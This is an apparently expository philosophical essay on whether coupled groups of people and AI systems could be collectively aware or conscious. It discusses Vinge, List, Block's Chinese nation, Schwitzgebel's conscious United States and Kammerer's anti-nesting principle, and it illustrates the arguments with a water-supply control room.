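# Collective awareness in coupled human-machine systems

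## What it would mean for people and machines to be aware together

Collective awareness is awareness that belongs to a group as a whole, beyond the awareness of its members. The group may include machines. People now do much of their work through shared displays, networks and AI systems, and some writers hold that people and machines connected in this way could think, notice things or even have experiences as one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a well-known statement of the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and one route he listed was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.

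Vinge counted the users as part of the system that might wake up. He wanted the designers of office networks to treat a group at work as a "combination organism", with something like rules of order to keep its attention on the task, and he wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give them information. It is less clear what he meant by waking up. His paper is mostly about intelligence, and a network of people and computers could presumably be superhumanly intelligent without feeling anything.

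He had many predecessors. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces the comparison of society with a living body back to Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer based his sociology on the comparison but did not extend it to the mind. He argued that consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal's body but diffuse in a society, which comes close to saying that only the society's members are conscious. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, by contrast, held that consciousness grows with complexity, and that the worldwide network of thought and communication, which he called the noosphere, would become "a single vast grain of thought". In 1982 the physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" for a simpler version of Teilhard's vision, and in 1993 the biologist Gregory Stock described a technological superorganism, Metaman,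 whose railways and communication lines grow much as arteries and nerves do.

Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that, because a brain has about ten billion neurons and the Earth will soon have about ten billion people, a new level of organisation should appear once those people communicate fast enough. Heylighen objects that the brain has more like a hundred billion neurons and that the argument leaves out how and why the new level would arise. He himself calls the global brain a metaphor, and in his earlier *The Global Superorganism* (2007) he complained that accounts such as Stock's collect analogies without working out the mechanisms. Researchers have since measured the integration of Internet traffic, but these measurements are of little use until we know which claim they bear on.

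### A control room

A small case is easier to think about than the whole planet. Suppose ten operators run a city's water supply from one room. Reports come in from pumping stations, road crews and customers. An AI system sorts them and writes a running summary on a display that everyone can see.

The people and machines in this room are *coupled*: their states continuously affect one another while they carry out the task. When an operator marks a report as a false alarm, the next version of the summary changes. The new summary changes what the other operators look at, and what they type in response goes back to the AI system. Ten people who read a printed bulletin are not coupled to it, because nothing they do changes it. When Vinge called for decision support that runs in both directions, he was calling for coupling in this sense. But systems can easily be coupled without seeming to be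 collectively aware. A driver and a car also affect each other continuously, and few people would conclude that the pair is aware of the road.

Now suppose that one night the water pressure drops in the northern district. One operator has the pressure readings. Another has a report of a power cut at the northern pumping station, and a third has a note that the station's standby generator is away for repair. The summary brings the three items together, an engineer concludes that the station will not restart by itself, and a dispatcher sends a crew. Next morning the manager says that the control room knew about the failure within four minutes. The manager might mean any of four things:

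1. *Shared awareness.* Each operator was aware that the station had failed.
2. *Group cognition.* The operators and their tools worked out together that it had failed, and no one of them did so alone.
3. *Functional awareness.* The room as a whole had the fact available for report, reasoning and the control of action.
4. *Phenomenal consciousness.* There was something it was like to be the room when it learned of the failure.

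Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, in that it makes the room more like a single mind. But a stronger claim does not imply the weaker ones. The room could have functional awareness without shared awareness if the failure were available to it for report and action while seven of the ten operators were busy with something else.

### What the members share and what they work out

Shared awareness does not require a group mind. It could be either of two kinds of attitude that Christian List distinguishes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. An aggregate attitude summarizes individual attitudes by some rule, such as taking the majority's opinion, and may be nothing more than an observer's construction. A common attitude is one that all members hold, that they all believe the others hold, that they all believe the others believe everyone else holds, and so on without end.

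The endless clauses in List's definition matter because coordination can fail when one is unsatisfied. List repeats a well-known puzzle about two generals on opposite hilltops who must attack together to win, and who can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may catch. The first general sends a plan but cannot know that it arrived. The second sends a confirmation and is then in the same position. However many times the messenger gets through, some clause remains unsatisfied and neither general dares to move. If the ten operators in the control room each received a private message about the pumping station, they would face a similar difficulty, since each would know about the station without knowing who else did. A warning on the wall, which the operators can see one another seeing, would remove that difficulty at once. The operators could also act together on a belief that none of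 them holds, if each privately distrusted the AI system's summary but supposed that the other nine trusted it. Even so, List's definition mentions only the beliefs of individuals, some of them about other individuals. Shared awareness may explain why the operators coordinate well, but it gives no reason to think that the room itself is aware of anything.

Group cognition is more contentious. *Varieties of Group Cognition* defines it broadly, as the collaborative performance of cognitive tasks such as remembering. In *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argue that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on their organisation and exceed the sum of their members' abilities. In one of their examples, a colouring game, each player in a network picks a colour, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same one. Success depended on the shape of the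 network, and groups finished sooner when players could see only their immediate neighbours. This is hard to explain from the players' abilities alone, because one would expect more information to help. In another example, about memory, people who learned a job together, such as assembling a radio, did better than a team put together at random from people who had trained for its various parts, apparently because the first group also knew who knew what.

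The philosopher Kirk Ludwig replies in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that none of this shows that a group thinks. When several people lift a piano, each of them is an agent of one event, the piano's going up, and there is no additional agent. Ludwig argues that "We solved the puzzle" has the same form and is true if each of us intentionally contributed to the solution. A person who solved the puzzle alone would need planning and memory, but that doesn't show that the group has them, just as four people can lift a piano without anyone having the enormous strength needed to lift it alone. Ludwig objects more strongly to a case in which no one intends the result. Pedestrians who cut across a lawn and follow one another's tracks can wear a nearly optimal network of paths into the grass, and Theiner and his colleagues count this as the group solving a problem. Ludwig says it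 is only as if they had solved one, because none of the walkers ever had that problem.

Ludwig seems right that "the group did it" does not imply "the group is a thinker", though he adds that a group with a mind of its own remains possible in principle. But his argument does not undermine the colouring results. The shape of the network made a difference, and one has to describe the group to say what that difference was. In the control room, likewise, three operators, an engineer and an AI system together reached the conclusion about the pumping station. This counts as group cognition as the list above defines it, because the work was spread across people and tools. Whether there was also a subject who did the work is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one takes awareness to be.

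### Awareness and experience

Following the philosopher David Chalmers, List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes two senses of the word "conscious". In the first sense, to be conscious of a fact is to know or believe it explicitly and to be able to report it, attend to it and use it in deciding what to do. List calls this awareness, and other philosophers call it access consciousness or functional awareness. It depends on what a state does within a system, so an observer can test for it from outside, for instance by setting tasks. In the second sense, consciousness is experience, such as the way a clarinet sounds or a headache feels to someone. In Thomas Nagel's well-known formula, an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Functional tests do not obviously detect experience. It seems possible to describe, without contradiction,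 a being that works exactly as a human being does but feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. Whether or not zombies could really exist, the description shows that the two ideas are distinct.

List's argument that groups can be aware begins with a minimal definition of an agent. An agent has states that represent how its surroundings are, states that represent how it would have them be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. People, dogs and some robots meet this definition. A thermostat arguably does too, but calling it an agent adds little because a mechanical explanation of it is better. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket do not meet the definition. A firm, a court or a state can if it has the right organisation, and List calls such a collective a group agent. He supports realism about group agents on the grounds that some of the best social-scientific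 theories of how firms behave treat the firm as having beliefs and goals, and that we should, at least provisionally, believe in the things our best theories refer to.

People can act jointly without forming a group agent. Two people carrying a piano down the stairs need intentions that fit together, but the intentions are theirs, and no third agent with its own beliefs comes into existence. Likewise, the ten operators are only acting jointly if they push the desks against the wall. The room is a candidate for group agency because it has a standing goal (keep the water running), a record of how things are, and procedures for acting on that record, all of which can outlast a change of shift. The evidence for joint action also differs in kind from the evidence for group agency. Spiegel (2026) compares experiments by Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who studies how individuals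 synchronise their intentions, with List and Philip Pettit's case for group agents, and notes that the latter rests on conceptual and logical argument.

One of those arguments shows how a group's view can part company with the views of its members. Adapt it to the control room. Suppose the rule is to send an emergency crew only if the station has lost power *and* its generator is missing, and suppose that three supervisors disagree about the facts:

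| | Power is off | Generator is missing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second supervisor | Yes | No | No |
| Third supervisor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each supervisor is consistent, a room that adopted the majority answer to every question would accept both halves of a conjunction and reject the whole. It can avoid this by voting only on the two factual questions and deriving the answer to the third. It then sends the crew, even though two of the three supervisors think the conditions for sending one do not hold. The room's position on whether to send a crew therefore no longer summarizes the supervisors' positions on that question.

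If a group agent holds an explicit belief, and can report it and use it in what it does next, then the group is aware of the fact in the same functional sense as a person. List gives the example of an investigation into what the FBI was aware of. He adds that an organisation can turn its attention to a scandal, and that his own university goes to sleep in the vacation and wakes only for an emergency. He means this literally, as "not just metaphorical", because awareness is a functional notion and the group has states with the right functions. The control room was aware of the station's failure if the summary included it, an operator could report it on request, the engineer could reason from it and the dispatcher could act on it. If the report of the power cut had sat unread in a queue, the room would have possessed the information without being aware of it. If the AI system had done the reporting,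 reasoning and dispatching by itself, the awareness would arguably have belonged to that system, with the operators only watching.

The weak point is the premise that a state's function is enough to make it a belief. Ludwig insists on original intentionality, meaning that a state must represent something whether or not an outside observer reads it that way. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age. Someone who shares this worry can say that the words on the display have meaning only because the operators read them, and that the room, like the tree, carries information without being aware of anything. List's conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts functionalism about belief, but doubtful otherwise. His appeal to social science also covers firms better than it covers a single room on a single night. To extend it, one would have to show that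 treating the room as an agent explains what happens there better than treating it as ten operators and a computer.

Nothing so far bears on whether the room has experiences, that is, whether there is a further subject, beyond the individual operators, for whom the night shift is like something. The operators may well feel a sense of unity, but that feeling would be theirs. Answering the question from facts about functional awareness requires what List calls a bridge principle, a rule stating which functional or physical properties go with phenomenal consciousness. Some philosophers deny that we need one. On Daniel Dennett's view, roughly, once we have explained how a system functions there is nothing left to explain, so the room's functional awareness would settle the matter. List puts that view aside as failing to take the question seriously. Among those who think a bridge principle is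 needed, some regard the true one as a necessary truth and others, including Chalmers, as a contingent law of nature. This disagreement hardly matters for the control room, where the answer depends on which principle is correct. List tentatively concludes that group agents have no experience, but *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he reached this conclusion too quickly.

### Two kinds of emergence

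People who believe in collective minds often say that awareness "emerges" from the interaction of the parts. This can mean weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their interactions but is visible only at the level of the whole. It can also mean strong emergence, the more extravagant claim that the behaviour of the whole does not follow from the parts and their interactions even in principle.

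The standard illustration of weak emergence is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid, moving one cell every four steps, though the rule does not specify any movement. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, counts such a pattern as weakly emergent because it is unexpected given the rule, so emergence depends partly on the observer's expectations. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, uses a firmer criterion, under which a state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts, together with outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step, even with unlimited computing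 speed.

Chalmers and Bedau disagree about strong emergence. Chalmers believes that there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without experience is at least conceivable. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", and observes that its defenders keep citing the same few papers from twenty-five years earlier. But he is objecting to wholes that act on their own parts through a power the parts do not supply. Chalmers's emergent quality might have no such power, so Bedau's objection largely does not apply to it. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, classes emergence as weak if it is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is at bottom physical, and as strong if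 it is not.

The control room's cognition and its functional awareness are at most weakly emergent. One could derive the order to send a crew from a log of every message, the software, and a good account of each operator's habits, without any new law of nature. If Chalmers is right, experience would be strongly emergent, but this would be true in each operator's brain too, so it would not distinguish the group from its members. Weak emergence is not a sign of a mind, since waves in water are also emergent, as Ludwig remarks, and they do not think. Formal tests of emergence can establish that a whole has something its parts do not, but this is far from enough to establish awareness.

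### When the claim is a metaphor

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of group minds was "plainly metaphorical". On his account, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. A poll of the workers would give us all the information in the claim about the class. This suggests a test: a claim about a whole is a metaphor if it predicts nothing that a description of the members would not. By this test, "The control room was nervous last night" is very likely a metaphor, since it means that most of the operators were nervous.

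If "The control room knew that the station had failed" is true in the functional sense, it supports predictions that a list of ten people's separate beliefs does not. A caller who reached any desk could have obtained the same answer, and the crew would have set out even if the operator who took the first report had gone home. If the display had gone dark before the summary appeared, the crew would have stayed in the depot, even though each operator would have known exactly what he or she knew before.

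Much depends on what the description of the members includes. If it includes every message and the wiring of the display, we can predict from it whatever the room does, because weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts and their interactions. By that standard every claim about a whole would be a metaphor, even the claim that a person believes something, given a complete description of their neurons. The fair comparison is with the members taken one at a time, without the organisation that connects them. The global brain does badly even by this lenient standard. We cannot tell from Teilhard's grain of thought or the ten billion people what we should observe if they were real, or what would count against them.

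The test is hard to apply to claims about experience. Someone who says that there is something it is like to be the control room presumably means that it literally has experiences, but a room with functional awareness but no experiences might behave in exactly the same way. The claim therefore yields predictions only when combined with a bridge principle, which links experience to something we can observe, and any evidence that the room has experiences can be no stronger than that principle.

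## Thought experiments about minds made of other minds

Functionalism about experience would supply a simple bridge principle. If being in pain is just being in a state with certain causes and effects, then anything in such a state is in pain, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or people. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block argued that this implication is a reason to doubt functionalism. He imagined a whole nation doing the work of one brain, and many later discussions of group consciousness start from his example.

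### A nation that works like a brain

Block begins with a version of functionalism that describes a mind by a *machine table*. For every state a system can be in and every input it can receive, the table lists what the system does and which state it enters next. Block gives the table of a machine that sells a drink for a dime (ten cents) and also accepts nickels (five cents):

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
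|---|---|---|
| Customer inserts a nickel | Releases nothing, goes to state 2 | Releases a drink, goes to state 1 |
| Customer inserts a dime | Releases a drink, stays in state 1 | Releases a drink and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

On a crude version of functionalism, a drinks machine wants a dime in state 1 and a nickel in state 2. As Block says, no functionalist believes this. But machine functionalists do hold that a person's mental states are the states in some vastly larger machine table.

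He then describes a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps inside it, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that lead to the muscles. A crowd of little men, or homunculi, sits in the cavity, where a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one entry in the table. For instance, when the card shows a G and a particular lamp comes on, one of them presses a particular button and changes the card to an M. None of them needs much intelligence, yet together they give the body the same functional organisation as you.

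In the best-known version, the government of China persuades its billion citizens to do this job for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio, satellites display the letters where everyone can see them, and an artificial body sends and receives signals by radio. The result is a coupled human-machine system with the satellites as its shared display.

Block holds that the nation could share a person's organisation even if only for an hour. A possible objection is that a person's organisation includes how they would react to a week of boredom. Block answers that a system's organisation at a given moment consists in what it *would* do in other states and with other inputs, and the nation meets that condition while its radios are on. He also thinks the nation's slowness does not matter, because we might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films.

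Block's Absent Qualia Argument against functionalism concerns *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. Suppose that having a toothache is identical to being in a certain machine-table state. The nation can be in that state. But if there is nothing it is like to be the nation, it is in the state without having a toothache, so having a toothache and being in the state are not identical. Block accuses functionalism of "liberalism", or ascribing minds to things that have none. The opposite fault is "chauvinism", or denying minds to things that have them, and he argues that no version of functionalism avoids both.

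Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that a table adequate to a human mind would require at least ten to the power of thirty million homunculi. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about it are not worth much. This is a fair complaint about the billion citizens, but it probably does not defeat the argument, because Block needs only the possibility of such a system. In many retellings, each citizen also acts as a neuron rather than a table entry, which reduces the number required to about a hundred billion.

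Block supports his readers' first reaction with an argument. He grants that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. But we can dismiss the doubt about brains because we know that we have brains and that we feel, and we have no such knowledge about the nation. We also cannot infer from the artificial body's screams that the nation is in pain. The organisers built the system to imitate someone who screams when hurt, which is enough to explain the screams.

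Block wants to establish who has the burden of proof. He says we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no good reason to believe the doctrine, no independent reason to believe the consequence, and no way of explaining the absurdity away. An independent reason to think that groups of people can be conscious would therefore answer him.

### From rabbits to the United States

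Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that anyone who accepts materialism should also accept that the United States probably has a stream of experience in addition to those of its people. By materialism he means, roughly, the view that you are conscious because the matter you are made of is organised in the right way. He does not claim that materialism is true.

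He starts with rabbits, which most materialists believe are conscious because their biology and nervous systems are so like ours. If those materialists are right, a conscious being need not be very clever.

The next premise is that aliens who behave much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours. Schwitzgebel describes two species to show how different the bodies could be. The *supersquids* have a thousand tentacles, and most of the brain is in the tentacles, whose parts communicate by light. Supersquids talk, make art and write philosophy. They can also detach their limbs and send them across the sea, which hardly disturbs their thinking because light is so fast. It seems arbitrary to say that a supersquid stops being conscious when its limbs swim off. Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered beings "contiguism".

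The *antheads* are imaginary creatures that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system but little intelligence. Antheads think roughly ten times more slowly than we do, but they are good company, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare, whom no single insect understands at all. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can have parts that are themselves animals.

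Schwitzgebel then argues that if a clever being can be conscious despite being scattered, or made of animals, so can a being no cleverer than a rabbit. A large group of people is scattered and made of animals. The remaining question is whether the United States has as much of whatever makes brains special as a rabbit does. Materialists tend to describe this as sophisticated information processing that serves flexible, goal-directed responses to the environment.

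He roughly estimates the amount of information. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, for a total of a hundred trillion. The United States has only about 300 million people, but each of their eyes has about a hundred million light-sensitive cells, and most of what people look at is partly the work of other people. If 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication between people, the country also has about a hundred trillion connections. And if 1/300 of the population is watching internet video at one megabit per second, that alone transfers a trillion bits per second.

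The estimate is generous, since the sight of a wall could count as a message from the builder. Schwitzgebel admits that attention filters out nearly all of this information, though he thinks something similar is true of signals between neurons. He also thinks consciousness probably requires much less, because a mouse has fewer than a hundred million neurons. But the estimate depends heavily on the size of the country. For the ten operators in the control room, the same calculation gives about three million connections, or only a billion if we count everything they see. A mouse whose neurons were as well connected as ours could have up to a hundred billion. A materialist could accept what Schwitzgebel says about the United States and still think the control room is far too small to be conscious.

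A large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel therefore points to how the country uses its information. Its army moves around a mountain instead of crashing into it. The country responds to attacks and watches for asteroids. It also counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries, which is a kind of self-representation. He doubts that all this shows less coordination or intelligence than a hamster's behavior does.

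Schwitzgebel leaves open whether roads and computers are parts of the country's body or of its environment. In a later paper, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2016), his best guess is that the relevant entity includes the residents and their artefacts, "especially their computers", but not the land or the unharvested crops. He wants to separate internal cognition, such as messages that people trade by computer, from the extraction of resources from outside. The argument about the United States does not depend on the answer. The answer matters more for the control room, where the AI system does much of the sorting and summarising, and without it little would be left that could count as the room's own information processing.

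A materialist can avoid the conclusion by denying that anyone is conscious, or by holding that only language users are. But the first view is hard to believe, and the second excludes dogs and babies and may still count a country that issues statements as conscious. The more tempting option is to require neurons or something like them, as Block and John Searle do. Schwitzgebel asks which feature of neurons matters. Andy Clark suggests high-bandwidth synchrony, but Schwitzgebel thinks this would wrongly exclude aliens who behave like us and work differently inside.

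The step that combines rabbits with aliens seems to me the weakest in the argument when you consider why each is on the list.

We count rabbits as conscious because their biology is like ours, although they cannot describe their experiences, and supersquids and antheads because they talk and act like us, although their biology is strange. The United States has a strange biology and does not describe any experiences. Schwitzgebel imagines a Sirian equivalent of the rabbit, a less clever animal with detachable limbs, and says that we would have the same reason to call it conscious. But part of that reason would be the animal's likeness to the supersquids, and the United States is not a simpler relative of anything we already count as conscious.

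### Can one conscious being be part of another?

A materialist could also object that people are conscious and that a conscious being cannot consist of other conscious beings. The second claim is an anti-nesting principle. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, adopted one when he stipulated that no organism that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain. He wanted to rule out the possibility that a swarm of bees feels pain as a single organism, and gave no other argument.

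Block shows how hard it is to state a rule against sentient beings having sentient parts. If a being that feels pain can have no sentient parts, then pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. If the rule applies only when every part is sentient, it does not exclude the nation, whose artificial body has no feelings. Block then tries a version that forbids only sentient parts that are crucial to the whole's organisation, and gives a counterexample to that too. In a distant region of the universe live people much smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them in ways that imitate our kind of matter. You settle there, eat the local food and breathe the local air, and after a few years your body consists mainly of these ships and their crews. Block thinks you would be as capable of pain as ever, since your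 synapses would work exactly as before.

The example does not commit Block to a conscious nation. The settler's neurons and psychology work as they did before, whereas in the nation citizens with radios perform the functions of a brain, and Block thinks the difference lies in how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, takes a similarly permissive view of nesting, on which whether ants are conscious does not settle whether their colonies are, or vice versa. Integrated information theory also has an anti-nesting rule, the exclusion postulate, but it rests on theoretical grounds. If the rule were merely stipulated, Block's settler would be a counterexample to it.

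Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a narrower one. Suppose that a whole is organised in a way that would normally be sufficient for some conscious state. On his Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle, it still lacks that state if some part of it plays a role that meets both of these conditions:

- **A.** Playing the role requires the part to have conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is, does or should do.
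- **B.** If no part played a role of this kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the conscious state.

Under this rule, the antheads can be conscious because their insects don't think about the anthead they belong to. A person whose neurons have been replaced by tiny conscious beings can also be conscious, since an ordinary neuron could do the same job without thinking about anyone. According to Kammerer, the United States cannot be conscious, since it behaves as it does only because its citizens think about it.

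The rule also applies to individual conscious states. If the tiny beings in your head conspired to make you talk about a theorem that no human could understand, you would keep your ordinary experiences but have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. Kammerer defends these claims with a version of Occam's razor. We should not ascribe consciousness to something when the mental states of other subjects explain its behaviour, which is why we do not ascribe it to a puppet.

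In the control room, the result depends on who does the work. A dispatcher who sends a crew because she believes the room is responsible for the water supply seems to meet condition A. But if an AI system without experiences could do her job, the job would not require conscious thoughts about the room, and the principle would no longer exclude a conscious room. Kammerer thought a country with simple computers in place of its inhabitants could not behave in a comparably complex way. That assumption is much less safe for a room of ten people and a capable AI system. The principle therefore appears to have the odd consequence that replacing people with unconscious machines removes an obstacle to the room's having experiences.

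Schwitzgebel replies that Kammerer's principle still allows other groups to be conscious, and his main concern was that some actual or easily arranged group is conscious. He adds that the principle may not even exclude the United States. He has in mind a scattered object made of people and perhaps their computers, but citizens who think about "the United States" may be thinking about a government or a territory.

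His second objection concerns a man called Leo, who processes video of an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he feels an obligation to the group. By Thursday he is well again and no longer needs that motive. If condition A covers motives, the group loses its visual experience of the trench on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday, although the video processing never changes. Kammerer could reply that the job never required Leo's thoughts, because someone without them could have done it. But with a standard that high, perhaps no job requires conscious thoughts about the whole, and the principle excludes nothing.

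Schwitzgebel also finds the appeal to simplicity ad hoc. Applied generally, it would cast doubt on ordinary minds and even baseballs, since the particles that make up a baseball could explain a broken window. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. It is far simpler to say that an army landed where it did because that gave it the clearest path to the capital than to account for every private's motives.

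The Leo case is the most damaging of these objections because it applies to the principle itself, not just to its use against the United States. To answer it, Kammerer would have to say exactly what a role requires, which his examples don't settle. Schwitzgebel still calls Kammerer's defence of an anti-nesting principle the best he has encountered.

### Where the meaning and the cleverness come from

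Other critics accept that one conscious being might contain others but doubt that the United States is conscious. Fred Dretske objected, in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because we use it as a thermometer, and that use does not make it conscious. Dretske thought that a conscious being needs natural representations, which do not depend on other minds.

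Schwitzgebel replies that the users of a thermometer are outside it, whereas citizens are inside the country. If depending on minds inside the system also ruled out consciousness, you could lose consciousness by inhaling tiny people whose actions became part of your brain's normal functioning. This reply seems good for the citizens but helps less with the control room, where the words on the display may get their meaning partly from people outside the room who designed the AI system and wrote the text it learned from.

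Daniel Dennett objects on practical grounds. He thinks calling the United States conscious is more misleading than false, because its behaviour is impoverished and its architecture is quite unlike ours. Schwitzgebel answers that the country does more than any individual, and that with care we can avoid being misled. We need not suppose that an angry country feels blood rush to its head, or claim to know what it is like to enforce an embargo. Dennett's advice is still sensible for smaller systems. The control room does very little besides keeping the water running, and someone who heard that it was conscious would probably imagine much more than the evidence supports.

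David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing, a further objection that the country's complex abilities may come largely from the abilities of its people, and only to a small extent from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth that has two intelligent homunculi in its hump instead of ten million insects, and they run its body by talking to each other. Plausibly, each homunculus is conscious and the mammoth is not, because almost all of the thinking happens inside one or the other.

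Schwitzgebel says that to exclude the United States on these grounds, one would have to show both that none of its relevant abilities arises mainly from relations between people and that no conscious being could owe its relevant abilities mainly to its parts. He doubts both claims, especially the second. A rabbit may spot a snake mainly through processing within its visual subsystems, which then pass on the result. On some theories of human consciousness, too, specialised subsystems do most of the processing and compete to have their results broadcast. Besides, the two homunculi exchange little information, whereas the country's 300 million people exchange a great deal.

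### One person and one AI system

That last reply does not apply to a person working with an AI system. Suppose an engineer is trying to find out why a pump keeps failing. She describes the fault, and the AI system suggests a cause. She notices that the suggestion does not fit the pressure readings, and the system proposes another. Together they find the answer. They are coupled, and may well have done something that neither would have done alone.

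But the pair looks much like the mammoth with two homunculi. The knowledge of pumps is in the engineer's head, the ability to search thousands of manuals is in the AI system, and only a few words a second pass between them. If Chalmers's objection is sound, the pair has no experience of its own, whether or not the AI system has any. One can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about the United States and still deny that the pair is conscious. He himself sees the appeal of denying that a car and its driver form a further conscious being.

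The objection is about where an ability comes from, so showing that the pair solved a problem neither could solve alone would not answer it. Two engineers on the telephone might do the same. One could test the objection by keeping the engineer and the AI system the same and changing only their connection, for instance by delaying the answers or cutting out the follow-up questions. If the pair did almost as well, its ability would lie mostly in its members. If it did far worse, the objection would be weaker, as it is for the players in the colouring game, whose success depended on the shape of their network. That result would remove one reason for doubting that the pair had experiences, but it would not show that it had them.

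The control room has eleven seats if we count the AI system as one. Eleven is much closer to two than to ten million.

### How several subjects could make one

Suppose one operator sees a red light on the display while another, facing away, hears an alarm. Each has an experience, but nobody yet has an experience of the light *with* the alarm. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) describe how experiences can be unified in a single person, as when the taste of a madeleine and a childhood memory belong to one field of consciousness and there is something it is like to have them together. The *combination problem* is to explain how the experiences of several subjects could come together to form a further subject. It comes from the debate about panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have experiences. Panpsychists need to explain how those experiences combine to form ours.

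A display showing "red light and alarm in the northern district" does not solve the problem. It combines two pieces of information, but if an operator reads it and thinks of both, that thought belongs to the operator.

Some people who believe in group consciousness don't think it has to be made up of the members' experiences. A functionalist could say that the antheads feel pain because of how their insects interact, and that what the insects feel is irrelevant. Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, takes the more demanding view that the group's perspective is composed of its members' perspectives. His example is a group that is aware of the most common age among its members, although each member knows only their own. This shows at most that the group's information can differ from each member's, which is a claim about functional awareness.

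Kramer recognises that he also has to explain how perspectives combine, and he considers Sam Coleman's argument that they cannot. Coleman models combination on hydrogen and oxygen in water, where the ingredients survive in an altered form and the whole has new powers. Suppose that one subject sees only red and another sees only blue. If both survive, there are still two points of view and no further subject, so combining them into one point of view means that at least one of the originals is lost. Someone who saw red and blue side by side would have an experience quite unlike either of the originals, because seeing *only* red is incompatible with also seeing blue.

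Kramer borrows a reply from Roelofs, who denies that an experience can belong to only one subject. Each of the two might have experienced only red or only blue while they were separate, and lost that exclusivity once they were connected. Kramer takes this to support his own view that a member's experience can change as it enters the group's experience without changing for the member. But in Roelofs's reply, as Kramer quotes it, the parts' experiences also change. If combination works this way, the operator who sees the red light should have a somewhat different experience when she becomes part of a conscious room, and it is unclear whether she could notice the difference. If her experience stays exactly the same, Kramer needs another answer to Coleman.

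Kramer thinks that what the group experiences would depend on its task, so a firm might be conscious only during working hours. A platoon might see and hear through its soldiers, because they have to tell one another where the enemy is, but would probably have no sense of touch. If one soldier hears a loud noise and another hears nothing, the platoon hears the noise, since its task requires it to respond to noises.

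Kramer's account describes which information a platoon would need, but it does not explain why the platoon should *hear* anything. When a soldier reports a noise over the radio, his comrades can act on the information without hearing the noise themselves. The task also does not explain why there is one subject for the whole platoon instead of one for each pair of soldiers who cooperate. Kramer calls his account preliminary, and it leaves the combination problem unsolved on both points.

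### What imaginary cases can establish

Our failure to imagine a combined subject is weak evidence that none could exist. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that humans cannot imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either, but that does not mean bats have no such experience.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Schwitzgebel pointed out another reason why intuitions about strange minds are unreliable. Everyday experience corrects our intuitions about physical tasks, but nothing corrects our intuitions about which aliens or computers would be conscious. This weakens both Block's doubt about the nation and the judgement that antheads are conscious, on which Schwitzgebel's own argument depends. He is therefore unsure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it,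 or a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

Thought experiments are more useful against general principles. Block's settler is a problem for anyone who accepts Putnam's rule and also believes that a person with working synapses can feel pain, and the Leo case raises a similar problem for some readings of Kammerer's rule. Neither case has to be real, because a rule about all conscious beings has to hold for possible ones too. The cases reveal a conflict between beliefs, which a philosopher can always resolve by keeping the rule and giving up the intuition.

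An author can also stipulate facts about an imaginary being that we would have to discover about a real one. Schwitzgebel stipulates that a supersquid's thinking remains fully integrated when its limbs are scattered across the sea, but we would have to investigate how integrated the operators and the AI system in a control room are.

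## What integrated information theory says about groups and their machines

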